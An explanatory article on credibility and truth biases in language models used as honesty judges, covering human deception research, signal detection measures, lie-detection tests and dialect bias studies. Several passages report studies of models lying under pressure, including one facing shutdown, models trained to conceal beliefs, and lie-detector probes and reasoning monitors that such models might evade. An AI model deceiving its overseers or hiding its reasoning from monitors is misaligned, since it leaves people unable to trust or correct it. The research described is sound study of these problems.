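# Credibility biases in language models that judge honesty

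## What a credibility bias is and how it is measured

Language models are computer systems that learn to read and write from large collections of text. People increasingly use them as judge models, which rate, compare or rule on statements, answers or arguments. A judge model may assess whether a witness is lying, rule on a claim for a fact-checker, grade another model's answers, or decide which of two models has won a debate. AI developers also use these verdicts to train and supervise new models, so a judge's errors can affect those models too.

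A credibility bias is a shift in how much a judge believes a speaker or text, caused by a feature that does not bear on whether the claim is true. Suppose a judge model reads two versions of an alibi. The first is "I was home by nine and I didn't go out again," and the second, in African American English (AAE), is "I was home by nine and I ain't go back out." Both make the same claim, so if the model accepts the first and rejects the second, the wording has changed its verdict. Dialect is one feature that can cause this bias, and AAE is the variety that research on dialect and language models has studied most. Fluency, confidence, polish and the name of the source can also cause it, but some of these are sometimes real evidence, which makes the definition harder to apply.

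It also matters what the judge is supposed to decide. Someone who asks whether the man with the alibi is "credible" might want to know whether he is lying, whether his claim is true, whether he has given a good answer, or whether he is a trustworthy person. If he misread the clock, his claim may be false even though he isn't lying. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* makes the same distinction for politicians, who may sincerely believe a statement that a fact-checker rightly marks as false. A man who sets out to deceive can also say something true by accident. A good answer has to be relevant, complete and clear as well as correct, so style legitimately counts towards it. Trustworthiness is a trait a person shows over many occasions, most of which the judge never sees. A cue can affect one of these judgments without affecting another, and in people it often does.

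### Credibility judgments by people

*Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 documents covering 24,483 judges who had no special aids or training. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They believed 61% of the truths and caught 47% of the lies. *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars* reports that people in the same data called about 57% of statements true, although experimenters usually present truths and lies in equal numbers. Psychologists call this tendency to judge statements true more often than they are "truth bias", and the opposite tendency "lie bias".

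The communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory holds that people presume honesty and do not consider that a speaker might be lying until something triggers suspicion. He regards this habit as useful because communication depends on it and most people are honest most of the time. However, it also means that a liar who triggers no suspicion is believed. There is some evidence that people are also reluctant to accept a machine's judgment that someone is lying. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, showed 373 people the verdicts of a fictitious AI lie detector. The more confident the verdict, the further people departed from it, especially when it was "deceptive".

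It is unclear how universal truth bias is. Levine reports that he has never seen lie bias in his own data, even in an early experiment that deliberately made participants suspicious. But in *Deceptively simple* (Wright, Berry and Bird, 2013), groups of strangers competed for £50 prizes by stating true and false opinions to one another, and judged only 46.7% of the statements true. A rival theory by the psychologist Chris Street can explain both results. According to *In their own words*, the theory is that people who lack good evidence about a particular statement fall back on how common lies are in that kind of situation. It therefore makes sense to guess "lie" more often in a lying game than at a family dinner. Low accuracy is a firm finding, and so is truth bias under ordinary conditions, though truth bias can reverse.

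Accuracy is low because the real signs of lying are weak, not because people look for the wrong ones. In *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, Hartwig and Bond (2011) found that the signs that make someone look deceptive overlap substantially with the signs that do accompany lying. People strongly associate lying with seeming incompetent (a correlation of 0.59) or ambivalent (0.49), and hardly at all with eye contact (−0.15), whatever they report about their own methods. *I Told You So!* describes an earlier review of 158 supposed cues, nearly three quarters of which had no relation to deception.

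Levine (2022), in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, adds that cues occur together as a general demeanour, such as confidence, friendliness or nervousness, and that a substantial number of people have a demeanour that does not match their honesty. An honest autistic person, for example, may come across as deceptive. A cue can therefore be slightly informative across the whole population and still mislead consistently about particular people, so a credibility bias can arise from the reasonable habit of relying on such cues.

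Accent is the best-known candidate for such a cue, but the evidence on it is more mixed than its reputation suggests. In *Why don't we believe non-native speakers?*, Lev-Ari and Keysar (2010) played trivia statements ("Ants don't sleep") to 28 native English speakers, who marked each one on a 14 cm line from false to true. Statements in a native accent averaged 7.59 cm, those in a mild foreign accent 6.95 cm and those in a heavy accent 6.84 cm. The listeners knew that the speakers were only reading the experimenter's statements aloud, so distrust of foreigners should not have mattered. Lev-Ari and Keysar concluded that accented speech is harder to process and that listeners mistake this difficulty for falsehood. When they warned a second group about this, the penalty disappeared for mild accents but not for heavy ones.

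Later studies have had mixed results. *The effects of exposure and explicit stereotypes on veracity judgments* (Barlow, Beardsley and colleagues, 2024) repeated a 2021 follow-up by Boduch-Grabka and Lev-Ari, using the original recordings and 216 British listeners. In the 2021 study, listeners without prior exposure to Polish-accented speech rated the truth of British-accented statements at about 60 out of 100 and Polish-accented ones at 38. In the replication, every condition averaged between 53 and 55. But the new listeners also understood the Polish speakers much better than the original ones had, so they had little difficulty that they could mistake for a sign of falsehood, and the result does not refute the processing explanation. *Does Foreign-Accented Speech Affect Credibility?* (Lorenzoni, Faccio and Navarrete, 2024) found that Italians rated foreign-accented speakers lower on social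 traits but did not rate their statements as less true. In *Lost in Pronunciation*, a master's thesis by Kuyucu (2025), 137 Turkish adults listened to personal anecdotes and judged speakers with non-standard accents less competent but more truthful, apparently because they seemed warmer.

There is better evidence that accent affects how people judge a speaker than that it affects whether they believe the speaker's claims. *Is Your Accent Right for the Job?* (Spence, Hornsey and colleagues, 2024), a meta-analysis of 139 effect sizes, starts from the pattern that people see job candidates with standard accents as more hireable. This does not show that people or models are more likely to believe a claim made in a standard accent.

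The evidence on processing fluency, the ease with which someone takes in information, is similarly mixed. Repeating a statement makes it easier to process and raises belief in it. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants and estimated a small but solid effect of 0.37 standard deviations, after correcting for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects. The evidence on legibility is less consistent. *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Schwarz, 1999) reported that people judged statements true more often when the print colour made them easy to read. *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) also varied colour contrast, in two online studies. High contrast sped up reading, so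 the manipulation worked, but it did not change truth judgments.

Hesitant speech lowers a speaker's standing more dependably. Researchers call a style full of hedges ("sort of"), hesitations ("um") and tag questions ("isn't it?") powerless speech, and listeners tend to rate its users as less intelligent, competent and credible. In a simulated trial, *The Effects of Hedges and Hesitations On Impression Formation* (Hosman and Wright, 1987) found that witnesses who used few hedges and hesitations seemed the most authoritative, and that these features also affected perceptions of guilt. It is less clear whether the style changes what listeners conclude about the matter itself, and early research did not establish an effect on persuasion. Expressed confidence also affects credibility. Researchers quoted in *Don't Hedge*, a JD Supra article for trial lawyers, suggest that people rely on confidence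 because they have little else to go on and assume that it tracks accuracy.

### Deficit, excess and evidence

The moral vocabulary for this problem comes from the philosopher Miranda Fricker's book *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). Testimonial injustice occurs when prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than the speaker deserves. *Who gets believed* (Decressac, 2026) retells her central case, in which a police officer disbelieves a Black witness because of racial prejudice, before weighing the testimony. The witness has a credibility deficit, while someone whom hearers believe more than the record warrants has a credibility excess.

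In *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi (2026) define a credibility deficit as *c* < *r*, where *r* is a speaker's reliability and *c* is the credibility the hearer assigns. The size of the deficit is *r* − *c*. They add that where attention is scarce, as in a ranking, one speaker's unearned excess of credibility can cause another's deficit. Fricker's concept is narrower than credibility bias in that it requires prejudice. A listener who mistakes the effort of following an accent for a sign of falsehood disadvantages the speaker without being prejudiced.

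Reliability is usually hard to know, so the matched-guise test presents the same content in two language varieties and compares the judgments. Decressac traces the test to Wallace Lambert and colleagues, who in 1960 had bilingual speakers in Montreal record one passage in English and in French. Listeners, including French speakers, thought they were hearing different people and rated the English voices higher on traits such as intelligence. Since the content is constant, a gap between the two ratings must come from the variety. But the gap could mean that one version is rated too low, the other too high, or both, and only a test with known truths and lies can distinguish these cases.

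A judge that responds to a cue when the content is held constant is not necessarily biased, because some cues are evidence. A cue is evidence of truth if it appears more often with true statements than with false ones, given everything else the judge knows. Epistemic markers, the words and phrases that show how sure a speaker is, such as "certainly" or "I think", can be evidence for some speakers and not others. If a witness says "certainly" with 80% of her true statements and 40% of her false ones, the word is twice as likely when she is right, so hearing it should raise a 50% probability that her statement is true to 67%. If another witness says "certainly" 80% of the time whether he is right or wrong, the word is no evidence that his statement is true. A judge that gives the word the same weight for both witnesses is making a mistake with at least one of them. Confidence is informative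 when the speaker is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the statements she calls 90% certain are true.

Relying on fluency is partly defensible. *Truth feels easy* found that people experience statements they know to be true as easier to process than statements they know to be false. How much a cue reveals also depends on the setting. Clumsy spelling is some evidence of fraud in an email that claims to come from a bank, but not in an asylum seeker's account of a journey. So trusting a plain claim more than a hedged one does not by itself show that a judge is biased. One also has to know how much evidence a hedge from that speaker provides. Bias is easier to identify with dialect, because saying "ain't" is no evidence of whether a speaker's alibi is true.

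### How people put the question to a model

A prompt for a judge model contains the text to be judged, any background material such as a case file or search results, and an instruction. In pointwise judging, the model sees one text and returns a label ("true" or "false") or a score, perhaps from 1 to 10. If the software exposes the probabilities that the model assigns to the words "true" and "false", an experimenter can also compare them to detect shifts too small to change the label. In pairwise judging, the model sees two texts and chooses between them. Their order can influence the choice, so a careful experimenter runs every pair in both orders.

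With either format, researchers can ask for the verdict immediately or ask the model to reason in writing first. Written reasoning lets the model check the claim and gives people something to inspect, but it may not mention the cue that decided the verdict.

The format also changes how much a small bias matters. A pointwise judge with a slight bias against a dialect will change its label only in borderline cases. If the same judge has to choose between two texts that differ only in dialect, the bias may decide every comparison, because nothing else separates the texts. A lopsided pairwise result on identical content is therefore good evidence that a bias exists, but a poor guide to how often it would change a verdict in practice.

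### Measures

The most familiar measure is accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right. *Indirect and Unconscious Deception Detection* recommends reporting it separately for truths and for lies, because overall accuracy can hide a large number of false accusations. Comparing the share of statements judged true with the share that are true reveals truth bias or lie bias. The flip rate is the percentage of matched pairs in which the verdict changes between versions. It should be compared with a baseline, since many models give varying answers to the same prompt. The direction of the flips also matters, because they suggest bias if nearly all go against one version and noise if they go equally both ways.

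Two further measures come from signal detection theory, which separates how well a judge can tell truths from lies (sensitivity) from how much evidence it demands before it believes (threshold). Wright and colleagues set out the formulas. Let *H* be the proportion of lies that the judge calls lies, and *F* the proportion of truths that it calls lies. Then

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)  and  *C* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

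where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(69%) is about 0.5. A higher *d*′ means better separation. A negative *C* means a lean towards "lie" verdicts. (Wright and colleagues' text gives the signs of *C* the other way round, but their formula and their data agree with the reading here: the players who leaned towards "lie" had an average *C* of −0.086.)

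An invented example shows the difference. Suppose the evidence for honesty that a judge gets from each statement is normally distributed, with a variance of one for both truths and lies, and that truths average one unit more than lies. The judge believes a statement if its evidence exceeds a threshold midway between the two averages, so it disbelieves 31% of honest speakers and believes 31% of liars. Now suppose the threshold is 0.3 units higher for speakers of one dialect, who are as honest as everyone else and whose truths and lies are just as far apart. The table compares this fault with another, in which the threshold stays midway but the dialect's truths and lies look only half a unit apart to the judge. All three rows assume equal numbers of truths and lies.

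| Judge | Sensitivity (*d*′) | Honest speakers disbelieved | Liars believed | Judged true | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold midway | 1.0 | 30.9% | 30.9% | 50.0% | 69.1% |
| Threshold 0.3 higher | 1.0 | 42.1% | 21.2% | 39.6% | 68.4% |
| Half the sensitivity | 0.5 | 40.1% | 40.1% | 50.0% | 59.9% |

With the higher threshold, the judge labels 11 more of every 100 honest speakers as lying, but accuracy drops by less than one point because the judge also catches about 10 more of every 100 liars. Someone who compared only the accuracy figures for the two groups would conclude that the judge treated them alike. The share judged true reveals the problem, and so would a matched-pair test: the verdict would flip in about 10% of pairs, and the dialect version would be the one judged false every time. Halving the sensitivity harms honest speakers almost as much, but the accuracy figures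 show it. Moving the threshold back would fix the first problem but would not restore lost sensitivity.

Accuracy scores can also hide bias in real data. Wright and colleagues' players scored 54.1%, almost the same as the 54% average in Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis, although the players leaned towards disbelief and the people in the meta-analysis towards belief.

How clearly accuracy reveals a raised threshold depends on how common lies are. If 90% of the dialect's speakers are honest, raising the threshold by 0.3 units lowers accuracy from 69.1% to 60.0%, an obvious drop. With equal numbers of truths and lies, the usual design in deception experiments, the drop nearly disappears. If only 10% are honest, accuracy rises to 76.7%, even though the judge disbelieves more honest people.

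## Lie-detection tests where the truth is known

The simplest test of a judge model uses statements that researchers know to be honest or deceptive and compares the judge's verdict on each one with the truth. This measures the judge's overall sensitivity and threshold. It cannot show which feature of a statement affected the verdict, because any two statements differ in many ways. It also cannot show whether the judge treats speakers unequally, because the tests don't include the same statement in two dialects.

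### Written statements

In the earliest tests, models called statements true more often than people did. *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* (Markowitz and Hancock, 2024) collected nearly 1,000 judgments from people and chatbots, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The chatbots called 67–99% of the statements true, while people called 59–64% true and were right 50–53% of the time.

The chatbots' range is so wide because the prompt strongly affected their answers, as a breakdown in *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (Barkett, Long and Thakur, 2025) shows. With a neutral question, the chatbots called 99% of statements true and caught about 1% of the lies. When the prompt said that half of the statements were deceptive, they called 67% true and caught 45% of the lies. Most of this improvement came from a lower threshold for calling a statement a lie. By the formulas in the previous section, the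 threshold measure *C* fell from 2.6 to 0.5, while sensitivity (*d*′), the ability to tell lies from truths, rose only from about 0.5 to 0.6.

In June 2025, Barkett and colleagues reported 4,800 judgments from eight newer models. They used 200 hotel reviews from a public collection, half of them honest and half deceptive, and gave every model all 200 under each of three prompts. In the neutral prompt, they asked whether the writer was lying or telling the truth. In the warning prompt, they said that the text "might be deceptive or truthful" and then asked which it was. In the base-rate prompt, they said that half of the reviews were deceptive. The table gives the percentage of reviews that each of six models judged true, followed by its accuracy. Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem step by step before answering.

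| Model | Neutral prompt | Warning prompt | Base-rate prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (reasoning) | 57.5 / 67.0 | 49.5 / 74.5 | 56.5 / 67.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.5 / 54.5 | 93.0 / 55.0 | 85.0 / 62.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | 66.5 / 69.5 | 29.0 / 59.5 | 39.0 / 63.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 79.5 / 62.5 | 65.5 / 58.5 | 55.5 / 55.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 92.5 / 52.5 | 69.0 / 61.0 | 74.5 / 56.5 |
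| DeepSeek V3 | 60.0 / 54.0 | 53.5 / 50.5 | 52.5 / 52.5 |

Most of the gap in accuracy between OpenAI's two models seems to come from the threshold for judging a review true. Under the warning prompt, o3 judged 49.5% of the reviews true and was right 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4.1 judged 93% true and was right 55% of the time. GPT-4.1 believed 98 of the 100 honest reviews and 88 of the 100 deceptive ones, which gives a sensitivity (*d*′) of about 0.9, against 1.3 for o3. With the same sensitivity and a threshold midway between truths and lies, GPT-4.1 would have been right about 67% of the time. Under the other two prompts, its estimated sensitivity was slightly higher than o3's. These estimates are rough, since GPT-4.1 disbelieved only one to three honest reviews under each prompt and a couple of different verdicts would change them noticeably.

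DeepSeek V3, by contrast, appeared unbiased under the warning prompt, judging 53.5% of the reviews true, but it was right only 50.5% of the time, about the same as chance.

Barkett and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are less truth-biased than other models but more truth-biased than people. The averages support the first claim, since the three reasoning models in the table judged 59.3% of reviews true and the other three judged 71.0% true. The second claim is not supported by a comparison with Markowitz and Hancock's human range of 59–64%, because 59.3% is at the bottom of that range. It is, however, slightly above the 57% in Bond and DePaulo's much larger collection of human judgments. The average also describes none of the three reasoning models well. Across the prompts, o3 averaged 54.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 44.8%, both below Markowitz and Hancock's range, while R1 averaged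 78.7%. Under the warning prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a pronounced lie bias and called 71% of the reviews deceptive.

Reasoning is also unlikely to explain the difference. DeepSeek built R1 and V3 on the same base model, which makes them the best-matched pair in the study, and R1, the reasoning model, was more truth-biased under every prompt. Barkett and colleagues left o4-mini, another reasoning model, which OpenAI released alongside o3, out of their averages. It caught only 7% of the lies under the neutral prompt.

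Hotel reviews have their own problems as test material. Barkett and colleagues accept that the models were presumably trained on this public dataset, though they consider the effect negligible. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) report in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* that the honest reviews came from genuine sources, while the deceptive ones were commissioned separately. A judge could therefore score well by detecting differences between the two groups of writers other than whether they were lying.

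### Interrogations and the opposite bias

Twelve studies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash found that the same model can lean heavily toward believing people or toward disbelieving them. In *The (In)Efficacy of AI Personas in Deception Detection Experiments* (2025), Markowitz and the communication researcher behind truth-default theory, Levine, gave the model recordings of people instead of written text. They varied the type and length of the conversation, whether the model received video or only sound, the proportion of liars, and the persona the model had to adopt.

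When people described their feelings about friends, the model judged 71.7% of them truthful and was right 57.5% of the time, its best result. When interviewees denied having cheated, it judged more than three-quarters of them to be lying. *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025), a statement from Michigan State University, reports that in one of the lie-biased studies the model was right about 85.8% of the lies and 19.5% of the truths. This implies a *d*′ of only about 0.2, because the model judged most people to be lying, and liars only slightly more often than truth-tellers.

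With equal numbers of liars and honest people, those two rates would average 53%, close to the usual human score. Outside the laboratory, the model scored below chance on one set of interviews that people judge with over 70% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 15.9% when Markowitz and Levine used a realistic proportion of liars. Because the model mostly answers "lie", a score that low implies that most of the interviewees were honest.

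Several differences between the studies could explain why the biases point in opposite directions. Wording alone can reverse the bias. With the same reviews, the warning prompt reduced the share that Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged true from 66.5% to 29%. The medium may matter too, because a recording includes a voice and perhaps a face, which give more cues to a judge that reacts to nervousness. The tasks also differ. A short denial contains almost none of the details that a judge can weigh in a hotel review or an account of a friendship, so the verdict has to rest on something else.

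A model's judgments may reflect an assumption about how common lies are in a given kind of situation, as in Chris Street's theory of human judgment. The model could have learned such assumptions from its training text, where most hotel reviews are presumably sincere and people under interrogation are often guilty. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and it can't fully explain the judgments. The base-rate prompt stated that half of the reviews were deceptive, but GPT-4.1 still judged 85% of them true.

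Some evidence suggests that the material can matter more than the model. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) found no significant difference between GPT-4o and Llama 3 in accuracy or truth bias. But when the models were given theories of deception, the effect on both measures varied substantially between datasets, especially for truth bias. A single figure for "the truth bias of language models" is therefore not very meaningful unless it is reported with the model, prompt and material.

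### Whether text carries signs of lying

Low sensitivity might mean that the judge is poor at detecting lies, or that the text contains few signs of lying. To find out which, Velutharambath and colleagues asked people to argue in writing for a given statement, such as that camels store water in their humps, and to report what they themselves believed. An argument counted as deceptive if it contradicted its writer's belief, whether or not it was correct. This separates lying from being wrong, which many datasets mix together. After a first collection in German, they gathered two more, in German and English, and asked for the writers' beliefs before and after the task, in case writing the argument had changed some of their minds.

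The textbook signs of lying, such as fewer references to oneself, more hedging and less sensory detail, had no significant correlation with deception in any of the three collections. In older English datasets, some of the signs correlated weakly with deception, but which ones did so varied from one dataset to the next. Classifiers that did well on the older datasets fell to about chance on the new arguments, and prompted language models did no better.

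This seems to conflict with a much larger body of work. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 25 years of attempts to detect lies from text and pooled 3,653 classification models, which averaged 74.4% accuracy. But researchers had trained most of these models on labelled examples and then tested them on more examples from the same dataset. Only about 24% of the models were tested on independent data, where the predicted accuracy was nearly five percentage points lower. Only 12% of the reports used statements whose truth anyone could verify, and 42% concerned fake reviews. Both sets of results make sense if classifiers largely learn the peculiarities of a dataset, some of which happen to separate its truths from its lies.

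The pooled results also give no sign that large language models detect lies better than older statistical methods. After adjustment for other differences between studies, predicted accuracy was 78.7% for large language models and 79.9% for the older methods. Only 12 reports had results for large language models, so this comparison could easily change.

Neither study rules out that some lies leave traces in text. Velutharambath and colleagues point out that their writers had little at stake and were trying to persuade, and that persuasive writing may look much the same whether or not the writer believes it. Lies told when more is at stake, such as in a frightened suspect's statement, could be different.

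With little evidence to judge by, four fairly small models (Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and GPT-4o-mini) called most of the arguments truthful when Velutharambath and colleagues gave them a simple prompt. When the researchers told some of these models to reason step by step before answering, the verdicts shifted towards "deceptive", most of all in Mistral-7B. One of these prompts produced a seemingly good score, but only because the model called every argument deceptive in a collection where most were. The larger GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B showed little of this shift and had a truth bias under every prompt.

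Barkett and colleagues suggest that reasoning interrupts a tendency to judge statements true. That would fit the results for o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the small models here, but not those for R1, o4-mini, GPT-4o or Llama 3.3 70B. So far, reasoning has often moved the threshold, but in no consistent direction, and it has not reliably improved sensitivity. There appear to be no published results for the frontier models of 2026 on this kind of test, which uses human truths and lies.

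### What the judges say they relied on

Velutharambath and colleagues also asked each model for a short reason with every verdict, and grouped the reasons Mistral-7B gave when it was wrong. When it mistook a lie for an honest statement, it often cited an honest tone, expressions of emotion, a coherent account or factual accuracy. When it mistook an honest statement for a lie, the most common reason it gave was that the writer had misrepresented facts or science. The model seems to have judged accuracy even though the prompt said that intention mattered more.

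Mistral-7B judged the honesty of four writers who made arguments about camels' humps. Two argued that the humps store fat and two that they store water, and in each pair only one writer believed the argument. The model judged all four truthful. It praised one writer for correcting the misconception that humps hold water, and another for correcting the misconception that they hold only fat. On closer reading, Velutharambath and colleagues found that the model often accepted false claims that sounded plausible or that the writer stated confidently.

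This suggests a credibility bias, but a model's stated reason may not be what decided its verdict. The model could have settled on "truthful" for some other reason and then produced the phrase "honest tone". To test whether confidence affected the verdict, someone would have to make the same argument less confidently and see whether the verdict changed.

### Lies told by other models

When the speaker is a model, researchers first have to establish that it is lying. A model that says something false may be mistaken or playing a part, or it may have learned to produce the sentence without believing otherwise. By contrast, a person who writes a fake review on request can confirm that it is fake.

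In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) asked a model a question neutrally, recorded the answer as the model's belief, and then asked again under pressure. In one scenario, the model would be permanently shut down if it played chess too well. If the second answer contradicted the first, it was treated as a candidate lie. The researchers produced about 200,000 examples from eight families of models, and then asked models to identify which answers were lies.

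Small models performed at about chance, while Qwen3-235B had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. AUROC is the probability that the judge gives a randomly chosen lie a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest answer, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Under the assumptions of signal detection theory, 0.98 corresponds to a *d*′ of about 2.9, more than twice o3's *d*′ on hotel reviews. Models also did better when asked whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than when asked "Did you lie?"

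These figures do not show that models are good at judging other models' honesty in general. Many of the lies were about matters of fact, so a judge with the relevant knowledge could detect them without any sign of deceit. Some prompts also showed the judge the instructions that had put the speaker under pressure. The labels are uncertain too. Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 check the candidate lies, which changed about a quarter of the labels, but GPT-5's agreement with a human annotator ranged from 60% to 100% across types of lie, with about ten examples of each. Finally, AUROC does not depend on the threshold for calling an answer a lie, so a judge could score 0.98 and still label many honest answers as lies.

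In a harder test run by the UK AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (*Did you lie?*, 2026) trained 13 models to conceal something. One type treated the user as a woman, for instance by using feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. A GPT-5.5 Pro judge read each model's private reasoning as well as its answer, and rated from 0 to 10 how confident it was that the model was lying. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on lies and on honest answers, was 0.82.

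Cooney and colleagues warn that this result is partly an artefact. They kept only training examples in which the written reasoning showed the hidden belief, often as more or less a confession, so a judge that could read the reasoning had an advantage. The result is therefore useful for monitoring models that reason openly, but it reveals little about how a judge assesses a speaker whose reasoning it can't see. The researchers also did not ask the speakers to hide anything in their reasoning, and they expect the method to become less reliable if more capable models learn to hide their beliefs there.

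As with human speakers, the wording of the question affects the verdict. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) compared two prompts for judging whether a model's answer was deceptive. The first offered a plain choice between truthful and deceptive, and the judge using it labeled many answers truthful even though they left out part of the truth. When the two prompts led to different verdicts, a human annotator agreed more often with the verdict from the second.

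Models lie in social deduction games, where some players have secret roles, but most of these games don't reliably record which statements are lies. In *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026), a GPT-4-Turbo judge reads transcripts of the game Mafia and names the two players it thinks are mafia, and the design treats everything those players said as a lie. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026) points out that a player's role does not establish whether a particular statement is true. *WOLF* (2025) makes a similar criticism of earlier games, in which models lied readily but were poor at noticing others' lies.

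The closest thing to a test of current frontier models is a game from November 2026. In *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026), four agents chose among four rooms, one of which carried a one-point penalty. One agent knew which room that was, and the others did not know that anyone had this information. When the informed agent gave an honest warning, 84% of the Claude Opus 5 agents and 65% of the GPT-5.6 Sol agents that received it voiced doubt. Across all models, 44% of the agents that voiced doubt then entered the bad room, compared with 21% of those that did not.

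In another version, the game told all the agents that one of them knew about the bad room, and the share of honest games in which someone entered it fell from 88% to 0.4%. So these models were not simply suspicious of one another. "Doubt" in this study included asking for a justification, which is reasonable when there is no sign that anyone knows. The analysis of doubt covered only honest warnings, so it cannot show how well the models distinguished them from false ones.

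### Surface cues in judgments of models

Results from the same game hint that presentation affects belief. Casey and colleagues used two methods to make a Qwen model more honest. One version gave longer warnings, and 4% of the agents that heard them voiced doubt, compared with 37% for the other version's one-line warnings. The longer warnings may have been more convincing because of their length or because they contained better reasons, and the experiment can't separate the two.

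Stronger evidence of reliance on surface features comes from models trained to detect lies. When Hopkins and colleagues trained Gemma 3 models on some types of lie, their AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on those types but plateaued at 0.70–0.75 on others. What the models learned carried over between similar-looking settings, such as two kinds of pretended inability, but not from factual lies to role-play. Hopkins and colleagues infer that the detectors had learned the appearance of each setting rather than general signs of lying.

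von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found a similar weakness in probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its words. They built tests in which a misleading cue pointed the wrong way. In one, a model had to answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets, and the probe had to assess a wrong answer that followed the instruction, "[11]", and a right answer that broke it, "(13)". Each of the eight existing probes failed at least one of the three tests of this kind. There appears to be no equivalent test of prompted judges assessing other models' lies, so it is not known how much their verdicts depend on such cues.

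## Same content, different dialect or accent

Researchers use the matched-guise test to isolate the effect of dialect or accent on a model's judgments. They first used it to study what language models assume about speakers of African American English (AAE), and later extended it to other varieties. They have repeatedly found bias, but nearly always in judgments of traits such as intelligence or laziness. Researchers don't yet know if the bias also affects whether models believe what a speaker says.

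### How the test works on a model

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted the test from research on human listeners. They used 2,019 tweets in AAE, each paired with a translation into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation changes "be" to "am". They put each version into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and recorded the probability the model gave to various adjectives as the next word. The prompts never mentioned race. Because small changes in a prompt can shift these probabilities unpredictably, they used several wordings.

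The comparison usually takes the form of a log ratio. For an adjective *x*,

*q*(*x*) = log *P*(*x* | AAE version) − log *P*(*x* | standard version),

averaged over all the pairs. A *q* of zero means that the dialect makes no difference on average, and a positive *q* means that the adjective is more likely after AAE. If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.6% after the AAE version and 0.5% after the standard one, *q* is 0.18, an increase of 20%.

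Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4, for the adjectives they associated with African American English (AAE). The adjectives came from the Princeton Trilogy, a series of studies beginning in 1933 that asked Americans which words best described various ethnic groups. "Ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid" were among the five adjectives that GPT-2 and two other early models linked most strongly to AAE, and also among the five that people chose for African Americans in 1933 and 1951. Overall, the models' associations with AAE were more negative than any that the human studies had recorded. The comparison is loose because people responded to the name of a group, while the models responded to a way of writing.

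The researchers also asked the models for a verdict in a hypothetical trial where the defendant was accused of an unspecified crime and the only evidence was a text the defendant had written. The models convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in AAE and 62.1% when it was in standard English. In another trial, where the defendant had committed first-degree murder, the models chose the death penalty over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time for AAE and 22.8% for standard English.

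These verdicts are not judgments of credibility, because a tweet about bad dreams makes no claim about a crime for the model to believe or disbelieve. The figures also combine the translated pairs with a second set of tweets, in which the AAE and standard texts had different authors and subjects, though Hofmann and colleagues report similar results for both sets. Half of the test conditions behind the conviction rates used versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019, but the gap appeared in every model the researchers could test, including GPT-4.

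### One text at a time, or two together

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used the same 2,019 pairs to test whether bias grows when a model sees both versions at once. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini, all released in 2024, to rate each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, which formed six opposed pairs such as intelligence and stupidity, or politeness and rudeness. Each model rated every tweet five times, and the researchers used the most common score.

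The gaps are given as Cohen's *d*, which here is the average difference between the two versions' scores divided by the standard deviation of those differences. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. When the models were given one tweet at a time, they favoured the standard version on nearly every trait, mostly by small to medium margins. The gap for articulation was between 0.59 and 0.69 in all three models, while the gap for determination was below 0.2.

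Most gaps widened when the models received the two versions together. DeepSeek-V3's values of *d* rose by 52% on average, leaving determination as the only trait without a sizeable gap. The format did not force this result, because the models scored both tweets and could have scored them equally. Placing the versions side by side may draw attention to the wording, their only difference. The increase may not be general, though, since other Llama models had smaller side-by-side gaps than Llama-3.1-8B.

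This matters for any judge that compares two witnesses or two answers, but honesty was not one of the 12 traits. The traits with the largest gaps in single ratings were articulation, incoherence and unsophistication, which can describe either a text or a person. A model could rate a tweet as inarticulate without judging that its writer was lying.

### Other dialects and other languages

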